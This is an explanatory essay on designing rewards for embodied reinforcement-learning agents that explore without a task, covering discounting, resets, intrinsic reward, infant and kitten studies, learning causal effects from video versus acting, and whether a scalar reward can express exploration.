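# Reward design for embodied agents that learn by acting in the world

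## Agents, rewards and the problem of exploring without a task

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error which actions earn it the most reward, a number it receives at each step. The program is the agent, and whatever it acts on is its environment. An embodied agent has a physical or simulated body, such as a robot arm or a simulated walker, and its actions change what it senses next. Engineers usually give such an agent a task and compute the reward from how well the task is going. Designing a reward is harder when there is no task. A robot switched on in an unfamiliar house with no instructions could find out what opens, what moves and what breaks, which would help with almost anything its owner later asked for. The designer has to find a reward that makes the robot explore like this rather than spend its time facing a wall.

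### The loop

Time runs in steps. At each step the agent receives an observation and picks an action, and one step later it receives a reward and the next observation. Sutton and Barto, in *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of the field's standard textbook, write the resulting history as

S₀, A₀, R₁, S₁, A₁, R₂, S₂, A₂, R₃, …

where S is the state of the environment, A the action and R the reward. In the textbook case the state contains everything about the past that makes a difference to the future. A robot has less to go on, since a camera pointing at the sink does not show the stove behind it, and it has to make do with observations and memory.

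The agent's policy is its rule for choosing actions based on what it has seen and done. It is written π(a|s), the probability of taking action a in situation s. The agent learns by changing its policy to get more reward over time. Some agents also learn a world model, which predicts what follows from a situation and an action. A good world model lets an agent compare actions before taking any of them, instead of only repeating what has brought reward before.

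"More reward over time" needs an exact meaning. For a game that ends, the obvious choice is the sum of all the rewards until the end, which is the simplest form of what the field calls the return. For a life with no fixed end that sum can be infinite, so the usual fix is discounting:

G = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

with the discount rate γ between 0 and 1. At γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 at every step for ever adds up to 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10, and a reward that arrives at the tenth step counts for about 0.39 of its face value. At γ = 0 only the very next reward matters. The main alternative is the long-run average reward, which Farrahi and Mahmood (2025), in *Learning Without Time-Based Embodiment Resets in Soft-Actor Critic*, write as

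r(π) = lim (h → ∞) of (1/h) · (expected sum of the first h rewards under policy π).

The choice between maximizing long-run average reward and discounted reward matters for exploration. Any reward lost during a finite period of exploration, however long, has no effect on the average over an endless future. Discounting gives later rewards less weight, so exploration has to lead to higher rewards fairly soon to make up for what the agent loses while exploring.

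Small choices in the reward matter too. In an exercise, Sutton and Barto describe a maze robot that gets +1 for escaping and 0 at all other times, with no discounting, and that shows no improvement. Escaping after a million steps earns the same reward as escaping after ten, so the robot has no incentive to escape faster. A reward of −1 for every step in the maze gives faster escapes a higher total. Sutton and Barto also warn against rewarding the means to an end, because a chess program that earns reward for taking pieces may find a way to take them and still lose the game.

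### One life, no restarts

When the player dies in a video game, the program resets everything, and nothing that happened in one round carries over to the next. Researchers call these rounds episodes, and most of the simulated robots in the field's benchmarks have them too. For example, when a one-legged hopper falls over, the simulator stands it up again at the starting point. The physical world doesn't reset when a real robot fails. If the robot knocks a cup off the counter and breaks it, the cup stays broken, and if it wedges itself under the sofa, it stays there until someone frees it.

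In *Continual Reinforcement Learning Is an Integration Problem*, Meinert, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026) list ten properties they want from an agent that learns throughout its life. The first is a single uninterrupted lifetime, with no resets that erase the consequences of earlier actions and no outside signal marking where one task stops and another begins. They know of no published evaluation in which a single agent shows all ten.

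Resets help an agent explore considerably. Farrahi and Mahmood trained a simulated two-joint arm to reach for targets, in ten runs of a million steps each, with and without resetting it to its starting posture every 50 steps. Without resets, the arm failed or learned far more slowly in most runs. It often sat still or pressed against the limit of its base joint for long stretches.

Wan, Korenkevych and Zhu (2025), in *An Empirical Study of Deep Reinforcement Learning in Continuing Tasks*, ran four standard algorithms on five simulated bodies, first without resets and then with rare random ones. For an arm that pushes an object, the resets made almost no difference. For a snake-like swimmer, they improved the final reward rate of one algorithm, soft actor-critic, by 1,384% on the paper's measure. Resets helped partly because they moved the agent out of bad spots that it would not otherwise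 leave. The other reason is that, without resets, the sensor reading for the swimmer's angle fell steadily from 0 to −50 radians, so the agent kept getting readings it had never seen, even though they repeated the same few physical poses. When Wan and colleagues wrapped the reading into a single turn, three of the four algorithms improved by between 347% and 1,608%.

Removing the restarts can also change which behaviour a reward favours. The standard reward for the hopper is its forward speed plus a constant for staying up. Farrahi and Mahmood found that when a fall no longer ends the episode, but the simulator still picks the robot up, the best policy is to dive forward, fall and dive again. To get hopping back, they had to remove the constant and subtract 500 points for each fall.

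Every agent in these experiments had a task and a reward for it, but several still failed to explore. Farrahi and Mahmood recovered the lost performance by making the policy more random whenever its results got worse or stopped improving. This method doesn't work for an agent without a task, because there are no results to track.

In a single stream, the agent's current policy also determines which states and outcomes it meets, so, as Meinert and colleagues point out, failing to explore now limits the evidence available for learning later. For example, a robot that never opens a cupboard gathers no data from which it could learn to open one.

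### Extrinsic and intrinsic reward

The rewards described so far are extrinsic, meaning that a designer chose a task or an outcome and computed the reward from it. An intrinsic reward comes from the agent's own experience, with no task given. In *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning*, Belikov (2026) requires that the computation use only what the agent observes during its lifetime, and no hidden properties of the environment.

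The terms "extrinsic" and "intrinsic" come from psychology, where working for a prize or a high grade is extrinsic motivation and doing something for its own sake is intrinsic. Barto (2012), in *Intrinsic Motivation and Reinforcement Learning*, concedes that a formal line between the two is elusive. An animal's nervous system turns events into reward signals, so in that sense even the reward for eating comes from inside. The same learning algorithm improves the policy with either kind of reward, so the whole problem of building a curious machine becomes how to define the reward.

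Designers commonly add the two:

total reward = extrinsic reward + β × intrinsic reward

The weight β sets how much intrinsic reward counts relative to extrinsic reward. A can-collecting robot might earn 1 point per can plus a curiosity reward at each step, and if β is too high, it will neglect the cans. When there is no task, the extrinsic term is zero, and any positive β gives the same ranking of policies because multiplying every reward by the same positive number doesn't change their order. The ranking then depends on how the intrinsic term is defined.

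### A toddler in a kitchen

A fifteen-month-old on a kitchen floor, with no one rewarding her for what she does, pulls at a cabinet door and lets go. She drags out a pan lid, drops it, picks it up and drops it again, then goes after a remote control.

Herzberg and colleagues, in *Infant exuberant object play at home* (2022), analysed video of 40 infants aged 13 to 23 months frame by frame, recorded during two home visits of two hours each. They found 10,015 bouts of handling objects, with a median length of 9.8 seconds. According to *Let Babies Play!* (2021), a press release on the study from the Society for Research in Child Development, the infants spent 60% of their time handling objects, and they spent as much of it on boxes, stools and cabinet doors as on toys. The families were mostly white, well-educated New Yorkers, and the mothers were present throughout, so the exact figures may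 not hold in other settings. *Learning while developing*, the abstract of an invited talk at the 2026 machine-learning conference ICLR, describes infants' practice in general as "largely spontaneous, self-motivated, and frequently not goal directed".

This handling selects what the child can learn from. *Why AI systems don't learn and what to do about it* (2026) notes that even newborns affect their own stream of data by turning towards faces and speech. As infants grow, they change that stream faster. In *Natural Statistics of Infants' Everyday Motor Experiences*, Franchak, Rousey and Wang (2026) used wearable sensors to record infants' postures for up to ten hours a day. A larger share of postures lasted under a minute in infants aged 11 to 14 months than in those aged 4 to 7 months.

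Yu, Aubret and colleagues (2024), in *Toddlers' Active Gaze Behavior Supports Self-Supervised Object Learning*, tried to measure how much toddlers' choice of where to look helps learning. They took head-camera video of toddlers and caregivers playing with 24 toys, cut out the patch each person was looking at, and trained neural networks on the patches without labels. They then tested how well a simple classifier could tell the toys apart using the networks' learned features. Accuracy was 86.3% with the toddlers' real gaze, 83.8% with patches from the centre of the view, and 73.6% with patches from random places in the same video. Random gaze is a weak baseline, and the small gap between real gaze and the centre of the view suggests that much of the benefit comes from where the head points, which the child also controls. In a further comparison, the toddlers' recordings trained better networks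 than the adults' did, and the toddlers looked for longer at objects they were holding.

Varied movement also seems to help. Ossmy, Hoch and colleagues (2018), in *Variety Wins*, trained simulated soccer robots to walk along paths that infants had taken in free play, full of curves, sidesteps and sudden stops. Over 1,000 matches against each rival, that team consistently beat teams whose robots had practised on lines, circles and squares. But the robots' reward was extrinsic, based on distance covered towards a target, with penalties for falling. The variety came from the infants' paths, and nothing in the reward would have produced it.

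An engineer who wanted a robot to behave like the toddler would probably try prediction first. The robot's world model predicts the next observation, and training reduces the prediction error, the difference between the predicted and actual observations. This needs no labels or task, and every new observation provides a training example. But it doesn't determine how the robot should act. Passive prediction, where the learner predicts recorded observations that it did not influence, requires no choice of action, but an agent in a kitchen has to choose where to go. The designer therefore has to turn prediction into a reward, and it is not obvious whether to reward accurate predictions or large errors. A robot rewarded for accurate predictions can earn a high reward by facing a blank wall. Rewarding large errors, known as the surprise reward, gets the robot away from the wall but risks making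 it fixate on anything random.

The other obvious signal is a goal, such as rewarding the robot when the cabinet door is open. This reward does bear on what the robot should do, but someone has to choose the goal before anyone knows what the robot will find or need. Meinert and colleagues observe that, over a long life, nobody can list the relevant knowledge or future objectives in advance. The reward is also zero until the robot first opens the door, so it gives no guidance while the robot has to explore. The robot learns about pan lids only as a by-product, and a more efficient robot will learn less about them.

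### A room with a lamp, a screen and a box

To compare rewards exactly it helps to have a case small enough to work out by hand, and a unit for uncertainty. The unit is the bit. If the possible outcomes have probabilities p, the uncertainty, or entropy, is

H = −Σ p log₂ p.

A fair coin flip has an entropy of 1 bit, and four equally likely outcomes have 2 bits. A coin that lands heads nine times in ten has about 0.47 bits, and a certain outcome has 0. When outcomes are equally likely, the entropy in bits is the number of yes-or-no questions needed to identify the outcome, if each question halves the possibilities.

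Now take a robot in a room that holds three things.

The lamp has a switch with two positions. One turns the lamp on and the other turns it off, but the robot does not know which is which. Both arrangements are equally likely, and the wiring never changes.

At each step, the screen shows one of four equally likely patterns. The pattern does not depend on earlier patterns or on anything the robot does.

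The box stays closed. There is again an even chance that it holds a bell, and it rings when shaken if and only if the bell is there.

At each step the robot goes to the switch and sets it to either position, goes to the screen and watches it, or goes to the box and either shakes it or leaves it still. It senses only the object it has gone to, and only after acting. It knows everything in this description except the wiring and what is in the box. There is no task, so the extrinsic reward is always zero. There are also no resets.

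| | What the robot can do | What it then senses | Uncertainty at the start | Uncertainty after one try |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lamp | set the switch to either position | light or dark | 1 bit (which position is on) | 0 |
| Screen | watch | one of four patterns | 2 bits (the next pattern) | 2 bits (the next pattern) |
| Box | shake it or leave it still | ringing or silence | 1 bit (bell or no bell) | 0, if the try was a shake |

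The room contains 2 bits of lasting information that the robot doesn't have, and it can learn both in two steps by setting the switch once and shaking the box once. The screen produces 2 bits at every step, but after a hundred steps and 200 bits, the robot still has only a one in four chance of guessing the next pattern.

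## Watching and acting: what can be learned from observation alone

If a robot could learn everything it needs from recordings, it would hardly need a reward for exploring. The internet holds millions of hours of video of people flipping switches, opening boxes and filling kettles, and a world model can train on that video without moving anything. The usual argument that this cannot be enough is that recordings teach a model how likely events are to occur together, while an agent choosing an action needs to know how likely each outcome is if it takes that action. In general, the first set of probabilities does not determine the second.

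### A switch and a kettle

Suppose a camera in a house records, hour by hour, whether anyone presses a certain wall switch and whether the kettle is on. Half of all hours are evening. The residents press the switch in 90% of evening hours and 10% of other hours. The kettle is on in 80% of evening hours and 20% of other hours. The switch has no effect on the kettle. A hundred typical hours look like this:

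| | Hours with a press | Kettle on in those hours | Hours without a press | Kettle on in those hours |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Evening | 45 | 36 | 5 | 4 |
| Other hours | 5 | 1 | 45 | 9 |
| Total | 50 | 37 | 50 | 13 |

Someone who watches only the switch and the kettle finds the kettle on in 37 of the 50 hours with a press (74%) and in 26% of the hours without one. The 74% is fine as a prediction, so a guest who hears the switch click can bet on the kettle at those odds without losing money in the long run.

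A robot that presses the switch to get hot water does worse. Its presses don't depend on the time of day, so half of them fall in the evening, when the kettle is on 80% of the time, and half fall at other hours, when it is on 20% of the time. The robot therefore finds the kettle on 50% of the time, as often as if it had left the switch alone.

Setting a variable by acting on it, as the robot does, is an intervention. The computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced a notation that keeps interventions apart from observations:

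P(kettle on | press) = 0.74

P(kettle on | do(press)) = 0.50

The gap comes from the time of day, which influences both the switch and the kettle. Statisticians call a common cause like this a confounder.

A watcher who can also see a clock can close the gap. Within the evening, the kettle is on in 36 of 45 hours with a press and 4 of 5 without, which is 80% either way. At other hours it is 20% either way. The watcher then averages the two figures, weighting each by how common that time of day is:

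P(kettle on | do(press)) = Σₜ P(kettle on | press, t) · P(t) = 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.5

The ordinary 74% comes from the same sum, but with the evening weighted at 0.9 instead of 0.5, because 90% of the hours with a press are evening hours.

So passive data sometimes gives the right answer about an action, but the correction requires three things. First, the recording has to include the common cause. If the camera shows neither a clock nor a window, more footage makes the 74% more precise but doesn't correct it. Second, the recording has to include hours with a press and hours without one at each time of day. If the residents pressed the switch in every evening hour and at no other time, the watcher would have no data for estimating what a press does at noon. Third, the watcher has to know what causes what, because averaging over something that the switch itself changes can hide a real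 effect.

The recording often cannot supply that causal knowledge. Imagine a second house in which the switch feeds power to the kettle's socket, the time of day makes no difference, and the kettle is on in 74% of hours with a press and 26% of hours without. A camera with no clock would collect the same statistics in both houses. But if an agent pressed the switch at random hours, the kettle would be on after 50% of presses in the first house and 74% in the second. The same observations are therefore compatible with different effects, so the third step of the argument holds. The agent could tell the two houses apart with a few dozen of these presses.

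*General Agents Contain World Models* (Richens and colleagues, 2025) supports the second step by proving that agents with a wide enough range of goals cannot act on habit alone, without predicting anything. The proof assumes a fully observed environment with finitely many states, and an agent that can pursue any goal of up to n stages with a probability of success that is at least a fixed fraction of the best achievable. It shows how to recover the probability of each next state after each action from the agent's choices alone. The method gives the agent a choice between two goals that begin with different moves. For example, both goals may require pressing a button ten times, but one succeeds if a light comes on at most three times and the other if it comes on more than three times. The agent's first move shows which outcome it treats as more likely. Raising the threshold until the choice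 flips gives an estimate of how often pressing the button turns on the light.

The estimate becomes more accurate as n grows. The proof does not cover agents that pursue only goals one step away. It also does not depend on how the agent acquired its knowledge, so it leaves open whether observation alone could have been enough.

### Treating one's own actions as evidence

Hidden common causes are especially harmful to a model that learns to predict what an expert does and then acts on its own predictions. Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021) illustrate the problem in *Shaking the foundations* with two boxes, one holding a prize and the other a frog. The expert knows which box holds the prize and always opens that one. A model trains on many recordings of the expert's choice and the result, but the recordings leave out what the expert knew. The model's predictions are still flawless, because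 once the expert reaches for box 1, the prize must be in it.

When the model has to choose a box itself, it has no information about where the prize is, so it picks each box with probability one half. It then treats its own choice as evidence of where the prize is, just as it treated the expert's. As a result, it predicts with certainty that the box it opens contains the prize, when the correct probability is one half. Ortega and colleagues call this a self-delusion.

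The error comes from one factor in the calculation. Write θ for the hidden fact, a for the action and o for what the model then observes. A model that treats its action as evidence computes

P(θ | a, o) ∝ P(θ) · P(a | θ) · P(o | θ, a)

while a model that treats its action as an intervention computes

P(θ | do(a), o) ∝ P(θ) · P(o | θ, a).

The factor P(a | θ) is the probability that an expert who knew θ would have taken action a. It belongs in the sum when an expert acted, but not when the model chose action a without knowing θ. Without it, the model learns only from the effects of its actions.

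A second example from the same paper shows that the error can persist. Of five slot machines, the best pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. The expert plays the best machine 60% of the time and each of the others 10% of the time. Suppose the imitating model tries machine 3 and wins nothing. Under the first formula, the probability that machine 3 is the best rises from 20% to 33%, because the formula counts the model's own choice as evidence, and this outweighs the loss. Under the second formula, it falls to 8%. Ortega and colleagues print three sample runs of twenty rounds for each method. The model using the first formula settled on a wrong machine in two of its runs, while the model using the second ended up playing mostly the best machine in all three.

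More recordings do not remove this bias, even if they contain every possible sequence of events, because the expert's hidden knowledge shaped all of them. Ortega and colleagues' remedy is to have an expert available during training who shows, at each point the learner reaches, what the expert would have done there. They leave the case where only recordings are available as an open problem. They also note that the bias is too small to matter when the observations already reveal what the expert knew, as they would if the boxes were made of glass. A robot whose camera shows everything its human demonstrator saw is nearly in that position.

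### Kittens in a carousel

The best-known evidence that animals must act in order to learn comes from Richard Held and Alan Hein's experiment with ten pairs of kittens, reported in *Movement-Produced Stimulation in the Development of Visually Guided Behavior* (1963). One kitten of each pair walked around inside a striped drum in a harness. Bars and chains passed its movements on to the other kitten, which rode in a small gondola. Both kittens saw the stripes move in much the same way, but only the walking kitten caused the movement with its own steps. Eight of the pairs had lived in darkness until the active kitten was strong enough to pull its partner, at 8 to 12 weeks old. Each pair then spent three hours a day in the apparatus.

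Held and Hein tested whether a kitten stretched out its paws when lowered towards a surface, and whether it blinked at an approaching object. They also used a "visual cliff", a sheet of glass with a patterned floor just beneath it on one side and far below it on the other. The active kittens began to stretch out their paws after between 9 and 63 hours in the carousel, but their passive partners did not after the same number of hours. On the cliff, the active kittens always stepped off towards the shallow side, while the passive kittens chose the two sides about equally often. After two days of running freely in the light, the passive kittens passed the tests too.

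The watcher in the kettle house sees plenty of presses but infers the wrong number from them. The passive kitten had a different problem. It could move its legs in the gondola, but those movements did not correspond to anything it saw, so its experience contained no data on how its own steps change its view.

A passive kitten might also have failed because it was frightened, or because it had learned to ignore what it saw. *Rediscovering Richard Held* (Bermejo, Hüg and Di Paolo, 2020) describes three experiments from 1970 in which Hein and his co-workers looked into this. In one, each kitten walked with only one eye open and rode with only the other open. It then passed the tests with the eye it had used for walking and failed them with the other, which is hard to explain by fear. In another, kittens that began as passengers and later took turns walking needed many more hours to learn the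 paw response than kittens that had walked from the start. In the third, kittens could not guide a reach using an eye that had never seen their own limbs.

Walking freely was not enough for kittens to learn to steer by sight. Hein (1980), in *Animal Preparations to Assess Neurophysiological Effects of Bio-Dynamic Environments*, a progress report to the US Navy, describes five kittens reared in the dark, then given one paralysed eye and one closed eye. They lived in a normally lit laboratory for twelve weeks and kept bumping into things. In the thirteenth week the nerves began to regrow and the paralysed eye started to move again. A week later the kittens crossed an obstacle course quickly without touching anything. Four kittens with permanent paralysis still failed after a year. Cats that had learned to see normally before the operation could still steer by the paralysed eye, so moving the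 eye mattered for learning the skill but not for using it.

Other laboratories had trouble reproducing the carousel result. Bermejo and colleagues report that in 1988 Walk and co-workers showed toy cars racing round a track to some kittens that could not walk around. These kittens could tell the deep side of the cliff from the shallow side, but kittens with similar exposure to light and nothing interesting to look at could not. Walk's group concluded that attention, not self-movement, makes the difference. Bermejo and colleagues object that the watching kittens moved their heads freely and often, so the experiment does not separate the effect of attention from that of small movements.

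Human studies ran into similar difficulties. Held found that people wearing prisms that shift the view sideways corrected their aim if they moved their own hand, but not if an experimenter moved it for them. Bermejo and colleagues list seven later studies that found no significant difference between the two conditions. By the late 1970s, most researchers in the area thought that moving oneself helps this kind of learning but is not essential to it.

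Bermejo and colleagues think much of the disagreement comes from treating "active" and "passive" as a simple pair. They separate at least three things an active learner does: start a movement, control it as it unfolds, and monitor what is happening. A passenger may monitor the movement without starting or controlling it. In their own study, an experimenter used a sling to move blindfolded people's arms towards a sound. Although both counted as passive, one participant said she had been practically asleep, while another had followed the movement of his arm very closely.

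On this evidence, a weaker reading of the carousel experiment does better, in which the learner needs experience where changes in what it senses line up with movements of its own body. Small movements of the head or eyes may supply much of that experience. The stronger reading, that an animal must walk to learn to see depth, does not hold up.

### Learning to experiment from records of experiments

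Pearl argues that a system that fits observed data, whatever it optimises, stays at the level of association and cannot reason about actions or experiments. In *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models*, Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023) reply that this conflates passive learning with observational data. A learner is passive if it had no influence on its data, while data are observational if nobody intervened in what they record. A chemistry paper, for example, gives its readers the results of interventions even if they have never been in a laboratory.

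They tested the idea with artificial systems. Each has five variables, A to E, linked by a randomly drawn network of causes, so raising A might raise C and lower D. An agent can set any variable to 4 or −4 and see how the others change. It gets five steps to experiment. Then a cue names one variable, and the agent's reward depends on how high it can raise that variable.

During training, the agent learned only by copying recordings of an expert, without acting on any system itself. In each recording, the expert set each of the five variables in turn, used the results to work out which variables affect which, and then took the best action. D had no direct or indirect effect on E in any recording, but in the hardest test systems, setting D was the best way to raise E. An agent that had only memorised the effects in the recordings would therefore fail on these systems.

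Once it could act, the agent ran its five experiments, found the new link and earned close to the maximum reward. Simpler rules can also do fairly well in this game, so Lampinen and colleagues compared the agent's choices with four such rules, including repeating whichever action had produced the highest value and setting the variable most strongly correlated with the target. The agent's choices matched the optimal policy considerably better than they matched any of these rules. In a version with ten variables, a cue marked five as relevant, and the agent learned to experiment only on those five, even when no recording had contained that set.

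The result depends on acting at test time. Lampinen and colleagues trained another agent that could only watch the variables fluctuate before it had to choose, and a third that could not investigate at all. Both did much worse, even on the kinds of network they had trained on. Variety in the recordings also mattered. The main experiment used 1,277 network structures. With 428, the agent handled new links less well, and with 195 it did poorly. Real households have far more variables than the five in these networks, and their causes form loops, which the networks exclude.

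The same paper includes a small experiment with Chinchilla, a language model trained only to predict text. In a written guessing game, the model had to identify whether colour, shape or texture earned the reward. It was given four worked examples in which the rewarded property was always one of the same two. It could then identify the third property as the rewarded one by experimenting, provided the examples included explanations of what each trial had shown.

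None of this contradicts Ortega and colleagues, whose expert privately knew where the prize was. Lampinen's expert started each episode as ignorant as the learner, and everything that guided its final choice appeared in the recording. Copying it is therefore safe, as it is when the boxes are glass. Recordings of people usually fall somewhere between these two cases. A robot watching a cook reach straight for the right cupboard sees how to fetch salt but not how to search for it.

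It also does not refute the third step of the argument. The recordings did not show that D affects E in the test systems, and the agent learned this by intervening. It learned the procedure for discovering such facts from watching the recordings alone.

### Models trained on video and recorded play

Since 2025, several groups have tested how much real robots and agents in complicated games can learn from watching. In *V-JEPA 2*, Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025) trained a world model at Meta in two stages. The first used more than a million hours of internet video. The researchers hid patches of each clip and trained the model to predict learned features of those patches rather than their exact pixels. After this stage, the model could fill in missing parts of a video, but its predictions did not account for an agent's actions.

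The second stage added actions, using less than 62 hours of video of a robot arm under human remote control, along with the arm's recorded positions. The clips included both failures and successes, with no rewards or task labels. Assran and colleagues then gave the robot a picture of the desired result. At each step, the program searched for the sequence of movements whose predicted outcome looked most like the picture, carried out the first movement and searched again. The team tested it in two laboratories that had contributed no training data, with ten trials per task in each. For comparison, they tested Octo, a model that imitates recorded robot behaviour. Octo had already been trained on over a million recorded robot episodes, and the team trained it further on the whole dataset from which the 62 hours came.

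| Task | V-JEPA 2 with actions | Octo |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reach a position | 100% | 100% |
| Grasp a cup | 65% | 15% |
| Grasp a box | 25% | 0% |
| Move a cup already in the gripper | 75% | 15% |
| Move a box already in the gripper | 75% | 70% |
| Pick up a cup and place it | 80% | 15% |
| Pick up a box and place it | 65% | 10% |

The two systems also differ in that one plans and the other imitates, so the table does not measure what the million hours of video contributed. The researchers also helped the robot by supplying pictures of two intermediate stages for picking and placing, and by moving the camera by hand until they found a position that worked. Still, 62 hours is very little time to learn what an arm's movements do. The passive kittens similarly caught up after two days of moving about.

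In *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025) measured how much action data a world model needs. They trained their system, Dreamer 4, on 2,541 hours of people playing the video game Minecraft. In one experiment, they gave it all of the video but only some of the players' mouse and keyboard actions. They scored how well it predicted the results of actions on a scale from 0% (trained with no actions) to 100% (trained with all of them). With ten hours of actions, it scored 53% on one measure of image similarity and 75% on another. With a hundred hours, it scored 85% and 100%. In another test, they gave it actions from only one of the game's three worlds. It still scored 76% and 80% in the other two, which look quite different and for which it had only video.

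Hafner and colleagues then trained an agent entirely inside the world model, using the full set of recorded actions and rewards computed from the game's event log. In 1,000 hour-long test games, it made a stone pickaxe over 90% of the time, made an iron pickaxe 29% of the time, and found a diamond 0.7% of the time. No earlier agent had obtained diamonds from recordings alone. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023) reports that every copy of the previous version, which learned by playing, found diamonds within 100 million steps. That result counts any discovery during training, not the success rate per game, so the two are not directly comparable. They do show that recordings can replace a long period of trial and error.

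Two details of Dreamer 4 guard against the kettle watcher's mistakes. It predicts the future using the actions taken, without access to the agent's task. Otherwise the model could learn that diamonds tend to appear when the task is to find diamonds. The world model also trains on an even sample of play, without extra weight on successful stretches, because a model trained mostly on success makes over-optimistic predictions. An older Minecraft model, Oasis, shows what can go wrong. When a person playing inside it placed a few blocks, it soon filled the scene with large structures that nobody had built. In recorded play, a few blocks often precede a building because the players intend to build one.

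Work from 2026 has scaled up both kinds of data. In *RoboJEPA*, Zholus, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2026) kept a later version of V-JEPA 2's video-trained component fixed and trained the part that predicts the effects of actions on 6,692 hours of recorded robot actions, over a hundred times as much as before. Prediction error fell smoothly as computing power increased, and larger models succeeded more often on a real arm. In the object-handling tasks, models with at least two billion parameters kept the gripper closed after grasping an object, while smaller ones often let go.

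Video without robot actions helps, but the size of the gain varies widely. In *Open-HumanWAM* (2026), a model trained on 14,618 hours of robot data succeeded on 11.48% of test tasks it had not practised. Adding 15,901 hours of video filmed from people's own viewpoint raised this to 13.16%, and another 30,000 hours raised it to 13.94%. The gain was larger in *Learning Transferable World-Action Models from Task-Paired Human Videos* (2026), where a humanoid robot with no video pretraining scored 30% on unfamiliar tasks and one pretrained by matching different videos of the same task scored 62.5%. These figures are rough because each condition had only ten trials. In *SWAM* (2026), a robot without video pretraining scored zero on every real-world task.

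Success also depends on what the recordings cover. The AgiBot Research Team, in *GE-Act 2.0* (2026), increased its training data from 300 to 30,000 hours, and success rose from 17.1% to 44.1% on one robot and from 13.4% to 31.1% on another. The more the data covered a skill, the better the robot did at it, with a correlation of 0.80.

Liu, Huang and Shi (2026), in *I Act Therefore I Am*, give a theoretical reason why a modest amount of action data can teach a model a lot if it is varied. They point out that a model can predict well even when its internal variables are mixtures of the real ones, such as a blend of an object's position and its speed. They prove that a model trained on a suitable objective will separate d hidden quantities if at least 2d + 1 actions change the dynamics in sufficiently different ways. For ten quantities, that means 21 actions. The proof assumes that the observations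 lose no information about the hidden state, and that nothing outside the model influences both the action and its result, which is not true in the kettle house.

The third step of the original argument holds mathematically, but it rules out less than it seems to. Recordings that include other people's actions are full of interventions, and models have learned from them how objects behave, how to plan and even how to experiment. After a million hours of video, the robot in the room with the lamp, the screen and the box could know on arrival that switches control lamps and that some boxes ring when shaken. It would still not know which position of this switch turns on the lamp, or whether this box holds a bell. Recordings of other rooms cannot contain those 2 bits, and a recording of this room contains them only if somebody set the switch and shook the box. If nobody has, the robot must do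 it, and its reward has to lead it to the switch and the box rather than the screen.

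## Whether exploring can be written down as a reward

A reward that sends the robot to the switch and the box may not exist. Most researchers in the field assume one does, because they assume that a reward can express any goal. Richard Sutton, who co-wrote the textbook used in the first section, put this assumption in its usual form, called the reward hypothesis. It holds that everything people mean by goals and purposes amounts to maximizing the expected sum of a scalar (single-number) reward.

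Silver, Singh and colleagues (2021) go further in *Reward is enough*, proposing that maximizing a reward in a rich enough environment will produce intelligence. They imagine a kitchen robot whose only reward measures cleanliness. To do well, it would have to recognize dirty utensils, remember where things are and encourage children to make less mess. They expect many other rewards to lead to much the same abilities. Part of their evidence is AlphaZero, a program that mastered Go with a reward of 0 until the end of the game, then +1 for a win or −1 for a loss.

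If Silver and colleagues are right, exploring needs no reward of its own. The kitchen robot opens cupboards because knowing what is in them helps it clean. That seems right for an ideal reward maximizer, but they give no guarantee about how much experience a real learner would need. Their argument also doesn't cover a robot with no task, which has no cleanliness score to maximize.

Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2022), in *Scalar reward is not enough*, reply that an intelligent agent has several conflicting objectives and should receive a separate number for each. Suppose a car can take three routes, which score (10, 0), (0, 10) and (4, 4) for safety and speed. The designer wants the balanced route and adds up the scores with weights w and 1 − w. The extreme routes then score 10w and 10(1 − w), one of which is always at least 5, so no weighting selects the balanced route, which scores 4.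 This example only rules out weighted sums, because the designer could instead score each route by its lower number. But Vamplew and colleagues point out that a scalar cannot represent a stricter preference, in which any gain in safety outranks any gain in speed.

Their other argument is more relevant to exploring. If fuel becomes expensive, a car trained on one blended reward has to learn again, while a car that tracks fuel, time and comfort separately can adjust at once. Such an agent could even learn about things that don't affect its current goals but might matter later. Still, Vamplew and colleagues accept that a scalar reward is enough for an agent to acquire knowledge, so the dispute doesn't settle what that scalar should be.

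### Tasks that no reward expresses

Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, tested the reward hypothesis by looking for tasks that contradict it. They considered Markov rewards, the standard kind in the field, which depend only on the current state, the action and the next state.

Their simplest interesting counterexample has two states and two actions. In concrete terms, a robot walks back and forth between two rooms and presses a red or a blue button in each. Its task is to use different colours in the two rooms. Two of the four policies do this, so a correct reward must make both of them optimal and the other two worse.

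Write L and R for the rewards in the left and right rooms, and M for the highest total that any policy earns on a round trip. Then

L(red) + R(blue) = M

L(blue) + R(red) = M

The four rewards therefore add up to 2M. But the two forbidden policies, red in both rooms and blue in both, collect the same four rewards between them, so their totals also add up to 2M. Neither total can exceed M, so both equal M. Any reward that makes the two good policies optimal therefore also makes the two forbidden ones optimal. Discounting doesn't change this, because it only multiplies the right-hand rewards by a constant.

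The right action in one room depends on what the robot does in the other, and a Markov reward cannot capture that dependence. For the same reason, it cannot express the task of picking any direction on a grid and continuing to move that way. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) adds that no Markov reward makes it uniquely optimal to play rock, paper and scissors with equal probability. A Markov reward alone therefore cannot ensure that a robot explores by acting at random, since some policy with no randomness will always do equally well.

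It is easy to write a reward for any single fixed policy. As *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (2022) notes, the designer can give the agent +1 whenever it takes the action that the policy prescribes and −1 otherwise. But this requires the designer to specify the right action for every situation, and a designer who could do that would not need a robot that explores.

Abel and colleagues also prove that a task can have a working reward in each of several environments but no single reward that works in all of them. They take this to mean that the designer must know exactly which environment the agent will face, but someone sending a robot into an unfamiliar house doesn't know that.

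### When the hypothesis holds

In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022) worked out the exact conditions under which a goal can be expressed as a reward. They treat a goal as preferences over histories, which are the possible sequences of an agent's observations and actions, and over gambles between histories.

Four of the five conditions come from the classical theory of rational choice. The preferences must cover every pair of options and must not be circular. If one option is better than another, mixing each with the same chance of a third must not change their order. For any option ranked between a better and a worse one, some gamble between those two must be exactly as good as the middle option. When all four conditions hold, a utility u assigns a number to each history so that the preferred option is always the one with the higher expected utility.

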